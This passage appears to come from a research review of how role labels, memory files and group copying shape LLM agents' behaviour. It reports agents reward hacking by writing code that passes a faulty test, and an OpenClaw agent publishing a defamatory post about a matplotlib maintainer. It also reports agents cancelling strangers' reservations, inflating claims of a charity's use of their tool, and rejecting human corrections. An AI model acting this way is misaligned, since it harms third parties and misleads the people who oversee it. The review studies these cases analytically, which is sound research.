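| Manager who had championed it for decades | 2,000 | Gave it 69% of $50 million on average |

The first two rows repeat Staw's comparison. The model gave slightly less to a failing division when it had chosen that division itself, a responsibility effect of −$0.53 million. But the researchers also told the model in the first row that senior managers were watching and that its job depended on sound judgment. The new investor received no such warning, so the warning may have caused the difference.

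The adviser's answers are harder to interpret. After the original division recovered, the model backed a plan to stay with it in 5.6% of trials and a plan to move the money elsewhere in 85.8%. After the division declined, it backed moving the money in only 12.6%. A sensible adviser would do roughly the opposite. Barkett and colleagues report that the adviser supported escalation in 26% of trials overall, but that figure includes the trials in which it backed moving the money. It backed staying with the original division in 28 of 1,000 trials.

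In the paired condition, two agents exchanged three rounds of messages before the final decision. The difference between the escalation rates of 46.2% and 99.2% is far too large to be chance, but the "equal partner" role also changed the procedure. Partners had to decide together, while the vice president could ignore the assistant. Each partner may have gone along with whatever the other proposed, in which case the cause was agreement and not attachment to an earlier choice. The published allocations also contain an error, because the average shares for the two groups are identical to their escalation rates and cannot be combined to give the overall average of 48.7%.

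Of these cases, the manager most resembles an agent with a strong role label. The prompt described a vice president of finance who had supported one division for more than 20 years while it declined and its competitor improved. The manager also had stock options tied to that division, an insecure job, a divorce in progress and a child's college tuition to pay. The model gave the division at least 60% of the money in 97.45% of trials.

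The model's whole history with the division came from one prompt, so the result concerns an assigned identity rather than an earlier choice by the model. The prompt also gave the character a financial reason to keep funding the division, since its stock options depended on it. Barkett and colleagues compared the allocations with an even split but did not run a version without the backstory. A version that kept the money worries but removed the 20 years of support would show how much of the effect came from the identity.

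### Spending and repeated failure

Two later studies tested the sunk-cost effect, in which past spending makes people more likely to continue. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) gave gpt-oss-120B scenarios stating that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping would cost less, with and without a sentence about an earlier investment. The sentence made no difference under any persona, subject or label tested, whereas in people the effect is about 35 percentage points. Assigning a persona therefore did not produce a sunk-cost effect in this model when the prompt gave clear reasons to stop.

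*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) instead gave models a record of unsuccessful searches. Eight of the nine models with complete results changed strategy less often than they did after a neutral record. The rate fell by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points for seven of them and by more for Qwen, whose drop was already visible after two unsuccessful searches.

The researchers had prepared those records in advance, so the models were continuing searches they had never chosen. The study also detected no effect of where the record came from. A model may therefore repeat an approach because its prompt contains many examples of it, much as Choi, Hwang and colleagues' larger Qwen model continued a smaller one's shopping habits. This repetition would look like commitment to an observer. If Bram's memory held a dozen votes against Ada, he might vote against her again for the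 same reason, even if he had never decided she was a rival.

### Essays about Vladimir Putin

Bram chose the word "rival" himself, which might make it more binding than a label somebody else assigned. In *Kernels of Selfhood* (PNAS, 2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues tested whether an apparent choice affects GPT-4o. They borrowed a method from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people are thought to feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. In such experiments, people often move toward a position after writing an essay in favor of it.

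In a first study with 150 conversations, GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against the Russian president Vladimir Putin, or an unrelated essay about a statistical distribution. It then rated Putin's leadership on four questions. The researchers told it to ignore the essay and give its true view based on its broad knowledge, but its ratings still moved strongly in the direction of the essay.

The second study, with 900 conversations, varied whether GPT-4o was given a choice. In half of the conversations, the researchers ordered it to write a particular essay. In the other half, they said it could choose freely, but that one kind of essay would be more useful because they already had plenty of the other. The table shows the average ratings in standard deviations, where higher numbers are more favorable to Putin.

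| Essay | Ordered | Apparent choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Unrelated | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between the two Putin essays was 1.76 when GPT-4o followed an order and 2.32, about a third larger, when it had an apparent choice. To check whether it had simply written better essays when it could choose, the researchers had Claude 3.5 rate the essays for quality and for how positive they were about Putin. Controlling for these ratings did not reduce the effect.

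If labels work the same way, "Ada is my rival" might influence Bram more when he chose the word than when an operator told him to write it. But about three-quarters of the gap appeared without any choice, so an assigned label could still have most of the effect. The choice was also weak, because the researchers hinted at which essay they wanted. And GPT-4o only had to rate a politician in the same conversation, not give anything up or act on its new opinion the next day.

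### Objections to the free-choice result

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, objected that any text in a model's input can influence what it writes next. They repeated the first study three times and varied who supplied the essay. GPT-4o's ratings moved toward the essay's position whether the model had written it or the user had pasted it in, so the basic shift did not depend on the model writing the essay.

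Cummins and colleagues did not include the choice condition in their experiments, so their results do not explain why the shift grew when GPT-4o had an apparent choice. They argue that small prompt changes often have surprising effects, and that the words about choosing freely may be another example. Lehr and colleagues had suggested that the surrounding text could explain part of the shift, but not the part that depended on choice. In their *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), they reject the charge that they treated the model as human and offer new data that they say invalidate the objection.

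The comparison with people has also become weaker. In a replication across many laboratories, students wrote essays in favor of a tuition increase. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, the students' attitudes shifted toward their essays, but those who had a choice about writing them shifted no more than those who did not. If that result is right, GPT-4o's sensitivity to choice matches cognitive dissonance theory better than people's actual behavior.

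*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) tested simulated agents in three classic cognitive dissonance experiments. Some of the agents had a psychological theory of attitude change built in. A minimal agent without such a theory did not change its attitude in any condition, so a model's response may depend on how the harness asks it to decide.

### Earlier answers that the model never gave

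Newer models also respond to how a prompt describes their past. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 78 moral dilemmas with no agreed answer. They recorded each model's position on a seven-point scale, then presented the dilemma again with a different position, described as the previous answer of the model itself, the user or another AI. The models were generally more influenced by positions presented as their own.

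This bears on the same question about labels as Lehr and colleagues' choice experiment, though it is not a replication. The models had never given those answers, so the effect came from the description of who had given them. "I decided that Ada is my rival" might therefore sway Bram more than "The operator decided that Ada is your rival," even if the operator wrote both.

Such text may only be able to move a model so far. In another of Wang and Koch's experiments, models read arguments for positions that differed from their own. They moved 30% to 50% of the way toward positions one or two points away, but only 7% to 24% of the way toward positions at least four points away. An agent that has always worked well with Ada might likewise resist a planted note calling her an enemy, though the experiment concerned moral opinions and its results did not carry over to factual questions.

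In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), models answered a question, received advice and answered again, with their first answer either visible or hidden. They were more inclined to keep that answer when they could see it. The experiment didn't depend on planting a false answer, so it is better evidence that seeing its own recorded decision can make an agent less likely to change it. It doesn't show that the agent would also escalate, such as by spending more on a failing library or taking harsher action against a rival.

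### Views of the enemy in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games where harsher action was always available. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Its 30 options ran from complete surrender, which Payne scored at −95, to all-out nuclear war, which he scored at 1,000. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the scores.

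The models formed definite views of one another. Claude, for example, called GPT-5.2 a systematic bluffer after GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened more than it carried out. Payne writes that such descriptions emerged organically, but at least one seems to have come largely from Payne's own briefing. On the third turn of a game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 presented as its own assessment that the other side's leaders were erratic, prone to dramatic gestures and dangerously tolerant of risk. The briefing on one of the two countries had already described its leader in nearly the same words.

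The models' predictions were often good, with average errors of 85 points on the scale for Claude, 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini. But some of their views persisted after the behavior they were based on had changed. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons in every one.

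GPT-5.2's opponents sometimes kept expecting restraint. In one game, Claude held a large lead one turn before a deadline. GPT-5.2 had not followed through on a nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened to strike cities and won. In another game, Gemini predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 habitually didn't carry out its threats. GPT-5.2 instead chose several nuclear strikes, which the game's random accident rule turned into all-out war.

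In these cases, models were unprepared for an opponent's escalation because they had mistakenly considered that opponent restrained. The approaching deadline explains the opponent's change better than any label does. However, the deadlines came with different crisis stories, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

Assigned roles also appeared in the models' reasons for escalating. Every game designated one country the aggressor, and Claude once wrote, "My role as aggressor means I must press my advantage decisively now." Gemini called its reputation for unpredictability, which came from its character's briefing, a tool. But each model played both countries over the tournament, and Payne found that it kept its distinctive style on either side, so the model seems to have mattered more than the role.

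The rules encouraged escalation too. The side that chose the more severe action generally gained territory, and several crisis stories included warnings that backing down would look weak. No model chose any of the eight concessions in any game. A tournament that rewarded concessions would show whether the models escalated because of their earlier choices or because of the incentives.

### Copying what the group accepts

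Agents can also adopt bad conduct without any role or earlier commitment. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which 20,111 agents received programming problems where one of the tests contained a wrong answer. A correct program would fail that test, so agents could pass only by cheating, for example by writing code that deliberately returned the wrong answer. The instructions forbade this and told agents to report tasks they could not complete. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna.

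Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, which the software marked as accepted if they passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat also made other models cheat more often. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 did not copy the cheat in any of 84 trials and reported the faulty test each time.

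Vaid changed the record one feature at a time to find out what made agents copy the cheat. Adding a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw these cheats also cheated. Approval therefore increased copying, but agents could still learn a method that passed the test from a rejected cheat.

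In one comparison, agents saw the same cheat in the record, presented either as a teammate's work or as their own earlier attempt. All 84 agents cheated when it was a teammate's, and 72 of 84 did when it was their own. If commitment to an earlier choice had driven the cheating, agents should have cheated more often when the attempt was their own. Wang and Koch, however, found that models gave more weight to opinions presented as their own, so the effect of ownership may depend on whether the text contains a moral judgment or a working solution.

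Cheating also spread in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbors and nothing was marked as accepted. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. The share of cheaters on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Much of the rise came from new agents copying their neighbors, though someone who saw only the totals might think individual agents were becoming more committed to cheating.

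Similar copying could have contributed to the arson campaign in Emergence World, regardless of what Mira and Flora called each other. But in Vaid's experiments, copying a cheat had an obvious reward, a passing test, and the experiments did not include violence, revenge or relationships. They show that copying can rapidly increase misconduct without a role label, but they don't show that this happened in Emergence World.

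Warnings helped most when they came before the group had accepted the cheat. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unmarked cheat and 82% copied an accepted one. If hostile acts spread in the same way, the council software's approval of Bram's first hostile act may matter more than the word "rival" in his memory.

### What carried over to later decisions

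These experiments provide little evidence that models escalate because of their own earlier choices. Barkett and colleagues' direct comparison found a small effect in the opposite direction. The experiments provide better evidence that a visible record of an earlier answer makes a model less willing to change it, and that models assigned a detailed identity can spend heavily on a failing project. Neither result shows an agent acting more harshly because of a label it chose.

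Most of the studies also tested models within a single prompt or conversation. GPT-4o rated Putin soon after writing the essay, and o4-mini received the manager's 20-year history all at once. Payne's games lasted up to 40 turns and all used the same memory system, which showed each model the opponent's last five announcements and actions and kept major betrayals for longer. A betrayal lost about 15% of its weight each turn, leaving about half after four turns and a fifth after ten. The system stored what the opponent had done, but not the model's judgment of it. Payne did not run games with shorter memories or without the betrayal record, so the tournament can't show whether remembering betrayals led to harsher actions.

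Vaid came closest to varying what an agent carries forward. In one experiment, agents finished a problem and started another with an empty team record, but the earlier exchange was still in their conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record was also empty. In a second experiment, a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, and the figures were 39% and 32%. With 168 agents in each group, that difference could easily be chance.

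The notes are the closest thing in these studies to a memory store, and they passed on little or none of the tendency to cheat. The first agent may have written down facts about the task without recording that the team accepted cheating. A note such as "We get results by any means" might have had more effect. Vaid's networks also showed no lasting habit, as none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

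A test of Bram's commitment would need to separate the effects of the choice, the label and the record. One copy of Bram would choose the library project and store "I am the library's champion," another would make the same choice without storing the label, and a third would inherit both the project and the label. After several days of other council business, each copy would see the same poor visitor numbers and decide how many credits to spend. The researcher would then have each copy decide again as the losses grew and check whether its spending rose.

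## Agents that write their own identity files in AI Village and OpenClaw

The agents in AI Village have been writing notes for their own later sessions since April 2025, whereas the agent in Vaid's experiments wrote notes for a successor once. The nonprofit AI Digest runs the village as a public experiment. Models from several developers share a group chat, and each has its own computer, email account and internet access. The organizers usually set a new goal each week, such as running an event or selling merchandise. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes more than 15 agents working four hours each weekday. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, by Kozobarich, who followed the village as an outside observer, describes 27 agents working eight hours a day.

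Each prompt contains the organizers' instructions, the agent's whole memory document and recent events. After every 40 actions, the software prompts the agent to record whatever it wants to keep, adds the entry to the end of the document and starts a fresh session. When the document grows too long, the agent rewrites it. A role label in the document therefore reaches the model without the search that Smallville requires, and it stays there until the agent leaves it out of a rewrite.

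Leaving something out of the document can change an agent's behavior. Binksmith writes that an agent sometimes stops recording that it has a Twitter account and never tweets again, although the account still exists. The agent also keeps the document each time its goal changes, so a role from one project could carry over to the next.

### Leaders, taskmasters and saboteurs

One agent in the village was named after its job. In late May 2026, the organizers gave some of the agents the goal "Finetune your leader!", and those agents trained a model to be the leader. AI Digest's *[Temporary] Fine-tuned Leader* describes the result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote this profile, which may contain errors.

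The first version stayed silent for eight minutes, and the organizers switched it off. Another, built on a small Qwen model, sent the same confused message eight times in three minutes. The agents then switched the base model to Kimi K2.6 and voted unanimously to keep a version built on it. The next day, the leader opened the village's public website, found its own screen there and got stuck watching it. It told the others that the Fine-tuned Leader was caught in a loop and needed a restart, as if it were describing another agent. Gemini told the leader twice that it was describing itself. The leader acknowledged the messages but carried on, so having the name was not enough to make it recognize the name as its own.

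Once it got out of the loop, the agent did lead. It proposed that the team build a software toolkit for coordinating agents, gave each agent a task and tracked their progress. The team finished the toolkit in one session. The first section of the leader's plan for that day's memory rewrite is "Identity & Deployment." AI Digest also publishes the leader's list of facts it must not lose. The list includes its status as a temporary guest, each teammate's contributions and a warning never to open the village website again, but not a duty to lead.

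The leader spent only 12 hours in the village across three days, too little to test whether the role would last. Its memory may also have had little effect on its behavior, because the agents had trained it to lead and its teammates expected a leader. Nothing it did was extreme. A July post on the AI Village blog is titled "AIs finetune their own leader: A barking simpleton," which suggests a lower opinion of the result than the profile does.

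DeepSeek came closer to assigning itself a role. When another agent struggled in a video game they were testing, DeepSeek appointed itself taskmaster and demanded status updates every 30 seconds, according to the magazine Shaastra. "Taskmaster" may be the magazine's word rather than DeepSeek's, and the article does not mention whether DeepSeek stored the role or how long it kept making demands.

Agents become competitors when the organizers set a contest, such as a chess tournament. The system prompt includes the current goal, so the competitor role disappears from the instructions when the goal changes, but anything an agent wrote about its opponents can remain in its memory. A researcher could search these memories for rivalries that outlasted the contest.

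In another project, the agents built a role-playing game together, with their own roles assigned by chance. Each day, every agent secretly rolled a virtual die, and any agent that rolled a one had to slip a reference to an egg into the game's code without getting caught. Agents assigned this role behaved very differently. Kozobarich reports that some announced themselves in the chat, while others could barely play the villain at all. The village also voted out GPT-5, which had done nothing wrong, after DeepSeek read a hidden egg message into the spacing of GPT-5's badly indented code.

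### A verdict that survived its correction

The sabotage game left a false judgment in at least one agent's memory. The other agents voted out an agent called Claude Code after it had a technical failure. An organizer explained the next day that the failure had been real. The agents acknowledged this but let their vote stand, and one later recorded that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues."

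Like "Ada is my rival," that note is a judgment of another agent, in the writer's own words, that would reappear in later prompts. It has less basis than Bram's label, because the agents already had the correction. Kozobarich does not report whether the agent that wrote it treated Claude Code differently afterward.

Within a session, an agent can check its memory against its action log, but Kozobarich notes that errors in memory become harder to correct after repeated summarizing. Groups of agents can also hold on to a false story. The agents in AI Village once spent a day looking for a document that did not exist, and when humans told them so, they interpreted the correction as gaslighting. An agent later wrote a village history that describes this as a formative moment in which the agents chose their collective experience over official statements.

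The clearest escalation in Kozobarich's account involved a claim stored in memory, not a role label. During a project on global poverty, the agents built a tool for checking benefits eligibility and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automatic rejection. The agents treated the reply as proof that the tool was useful and recorded in memory that all future outreach should mention it. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

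Some agents have also changed when they reread their memories. According to AI Digest, Claude Opus 4.7 split its principles into a file of seven rules, which it read every session, and a file of past failures, which it opened only when needed. In some sessions, it may therefore have read the rules without the events that justified them.

### The attack on a software maintainer

*11 posts tagged “openclaw”* (Willison, 2026) describes OpenClaw as an open-source agent tool that runs on a person's own device and connects to messaging platforms. OpenClaw gives its agents a similar file from the start, called SOUL.md, which describes the agent's character. The agent reads the file in each session and can edit it if the operator allows. Emergence World's "soul" entries also let agents write text about themselves that appeared again in later prompts.

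In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. The agent's GitHub account was about ten days old at the time, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)*.

The agent had proposed a small change to make matplotlib faster, and Shambaugh rejected it. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* explains that the project requires a human to be involved in new code contributions. Shambaugh had also prepared this task as a way for beginners to join the project. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth including, so they would not have accepted it from a human either.

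The agent responded with a link to a post on its blog (Willison, 2026). The post was about 1,100 words long. In it, the agent accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping" and of rejecting the code because he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors," according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. About a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, usually where people had linked directly to its post.

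### Who wrote the identity file?

In mid-February the operator came forward anonymously, called the project a "social experiment" and published the agent's SOUL.md. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reprints the file. Comparing it with the default lines Shambaugh quotes shows where somebody changed the text.

| Line in the published file | Default version | What is known about its author |
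|---|---|---|
| "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" | "You're becoming someone." | Somebody replaced the default |
| "Have strong opinions." | "Have opinions" | Somebody strengthened the default |
| "Don't stand down. If you're right, you're right!" | None known | The operator could not say which model added or changed it |
| "Champion Free Speech." | None known | The operator could not say which model added or changed it |
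| "This file is yours to evolve." | The same | OpenClaw's developers |

The extravagant role label "Scientific programming God" gives the agent a high rank without describing any duties. The misspelling "Your a" is weak evidence that a person typed it.

The operator guessed that some of the file changed after he connected the agent to Moltbook, a social network for agents. He had a reason to prefer this account, since it would attribute two of the most combative lines to the software. Such a change is technically possible. Agents on Moltbook discussed a religion called "crustafarianism," whose website offered the title of prophet to agents that ran a script rewriting their SOUL.md. Nothing links MJ Rathbun to that script, but it shows how contact with other agents could alter an identity file.

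A dated history of the file could show when each line appeared. Shambaugh asked for one before the operator came forward. Without it, it is unclear whether the published file matches the text the model read before the attack. The agent ran for six more days after publishing the post, and either it or the operator could have edited the file in that time.

### Did the file cause the attack?

Shambaugh finds it easy to see how an agent with these instructions would write an angry post about someone who rejected its code. The line "Don't stand down" fits the attack especially well because it also tells the agent not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it. A model that reads this just before a human rejects its work can readily describe that human as a bully.

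But the file also included the instruction "charm over cruelty," and its one "real rule" began with "Don't be an asshole." Because the file encouraged both confrontation and restraint, its wording alone can't explain why the agent chose a personal attack over a polite complaint.

Other parts of the setup also made a blog post likely. The operator's messages to the agent included "Any blog updates?" and "Respond how you want," so blogging was already part of its routine. Models also learn from public code forums, where people have written many furious posts about rejected contributions. An agent with the default file might have done something similar.

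A researcher could test this by presenting the same rejection to copies of the agent with the published file, the default file, and the published file without "Don't stand down." The test would need several models, because the operator switched between providers so that no single company could see all of the agent's activity.

MJ Rathbun's behavior escalated sharply, from a code proposal to a public accusation against a named person, in a single step rather than gradually. Afterward, it kept submitting code to other projects and blogging about its experiences. The operator told it at one point to "act more professional," so its later conduct does not show how it would have behaved under the identity file without that advice.

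### How autonomous was the agent?

Shambaugh used GitHub records to reconstruct the agent's activity. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours into that period. This pattern is good evidence that software was running the account, but a person could still have sent it one instruction to retaliate. Shambaugh acknowledged when he published the analysis that this was still unclear.

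The anonymous operator denies requesting the post or reading it before publication. In a later assessment summarized by Slashdot, Shambaugh put the chance that a human had been posing as an AI at 5%. He thought the agent had most likely researched, written and uploaded the attack by itself, and that its operator then let it continue because he was interested in the reaction. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) objected that nobody can know without seeing the prompt whether the agent acted autonomously.

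In a later comment, the agent wrote that its operator had told it not to "waste tokens arguing" with maintainers. It named the operator as MJ, with its own account name in brackets, as though it had deployed itself. Shambaugh considered the comment confused and advised against relying on it.

### Identity claims on Moltbook

Moltbook, a site where agents post, comment and vote much as people do on Reddit, opened in January 2026. Researchers can use its public posts to compare how thousands of accounts describe themselves, but the posts don't show what is in the agents' memories or prompts.

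For *Humans welcome to observe*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 44,411 posts from the site's first five days and used GPT-5.2 to sort them by topic. About 11% concerned identity, but that category includes reflections on memory and consciousness, so only some of those posts would contain a role label. The most upvoted post, "A Message from Shellraiser," read like a coronation and treated participation in the site as loyalty to the post's author. Many highly upvoted posts also received many downvotes, so a high upvote count did not necessarily mean broad acceptance.

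Another account, KingMolt, described itself as "The King of Moltbook." *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) ranks it ninth by betweenness, a measure of how often an account connects others in the network. Calling itself king may have helped it get attention, but the top-ranked account presented itself as a culture magazine, so accounts could become central without claiming to rule.

Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, studied claims about AI agents as a group over 15 days in April and May. A post made a strong identity claim if it met condition A, identifying its author with AI agents, and at least two others. Condition B was a claim that agents share a situation, C a contrast with outsiders such as humans or AI companies, and D a judgment about what agents deserve, owe or are threatened by. Leaving aside exclusions for greetings, role-play and similar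 posts, the rule is

strong claim = A and (B + C + D ≥ 2)

"We agents all lose our memories, and the companies owe us backups" would qualify, but "I lead the council" would not, because it describes one agent's position.

Of 1,362 posts in the main analysis, 78 contained strong claims, and these came from 26 of 227 authors. Two authors wrote 44% of them, and five wrote 62%. This concentration can make the habits of a few accounts look like a trend across the network. Strong claims appeared in 11.9% of posts about legal events and 3.0% of posts about no outside event. But a single author wrote 46% of the strong claims about legal events, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when Cha and Kim accounted for correlation between posts by the same author.

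The count is uncertain because Qwen3.5 classified the posts, and when Claude Sonnet checked 50 that Qwen had marked as strong claims, it gave the same label to only 19. Posts with the claims attracted no more comments than comparable posts without them.

Cha and Kim did not test whether accounts kept a stable persona. About 81% of the strong claims came from accounts that made more than one, but an agent could repeat a claim because its operator put it in the prompt. One operator may also run several accounts. The study therefore shows which accounts made the claims, but not whether the agents chose those claims or how long they would have kept them.

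Studies seem to disagree on whether identity text affects an agent's behavior. *Form Without Function* (2026) finds that profiles on Moltbook rarely predict behavior. The words in an agent's profile and posts overlapped by only 2.3%, and 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched their profile's topic. But *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), in a review of earlier work, describes agents' behavior as depending mainly on SOUL.md rather than on feedback from others.

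OpenClaw puts SOUL.md in the agent's input, while a public profile may never return to the model after the agent writes it. A label in an identity file could therefore affect every session, even if the same label in a profile would have no effect. The profile measures are also crude. An agent that calls itself a helper can help without using the word, and Jiang and colleagues found that most activity took place in one general community, which would match few profiles.

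Jiang and colleagues also found a possible link between identity talk and harmful content. In the busiest hour of January 31, 66.71% of posts were harmful by their measure, and they note that this coincided with intense discussion of shared identity and moral alignment. However, harmful content generally rose with traffic, and one agent produced 4,535 nearly identical posts less than ten seconds apart. A few accounts can therefore increase the amount of harmful content without individual agents becoming more extreme.

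Some of the posts on Moltbook came from people. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that many of the most popular X posts about the site were fake, and 404 Media describes a large amount of human activity on Moltbook itself. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found that activity followed a daily cycle, which it attributes to the time zones of human operators. Agents could still be writing their own posts after people switch them on, but the cycle means an account's schedule, and perhaps its identity, depends on its owner.

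### Real targets and missing records

Unlike a fire in Emergence World, which destroys a simulated building, MJ Rathbun's post accused a real person. Outside a simulation, stored text can also lead an agent to cause harm through actions its designers never listed as options. In August 2026, an OpenClaw agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 found that a gym's booking site let it cancel other people's reservations. It tested this on the first person on a waiting list, moving its user from fourth place to third. Willison's excerpt from the exchange contains no role label, and the agent would not have needed one, because the cancellation served its user's request.

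AI Village limits this kind of harm by requiring agents to get the organizers' approval before contacting people or posting on sites meant for humans. The organizers added the rule after seeing agents overestimate how useful their messages would be. A similar check on MJ Rathbun's blog would have given a person the chance to stop the attack.

AI Village also has the records that the OpenClaw case lacks. AI Digest has released more than a year of transcripts to researchers, who could find each stored role, date it, and compare the agent's actions before and after. Although the village is not a controlled experiment, researchers could rebuild the prompt an agent received before it next dealt with Claude Code and compare what the agent does with and without the line about "falsely claiming platform issues."
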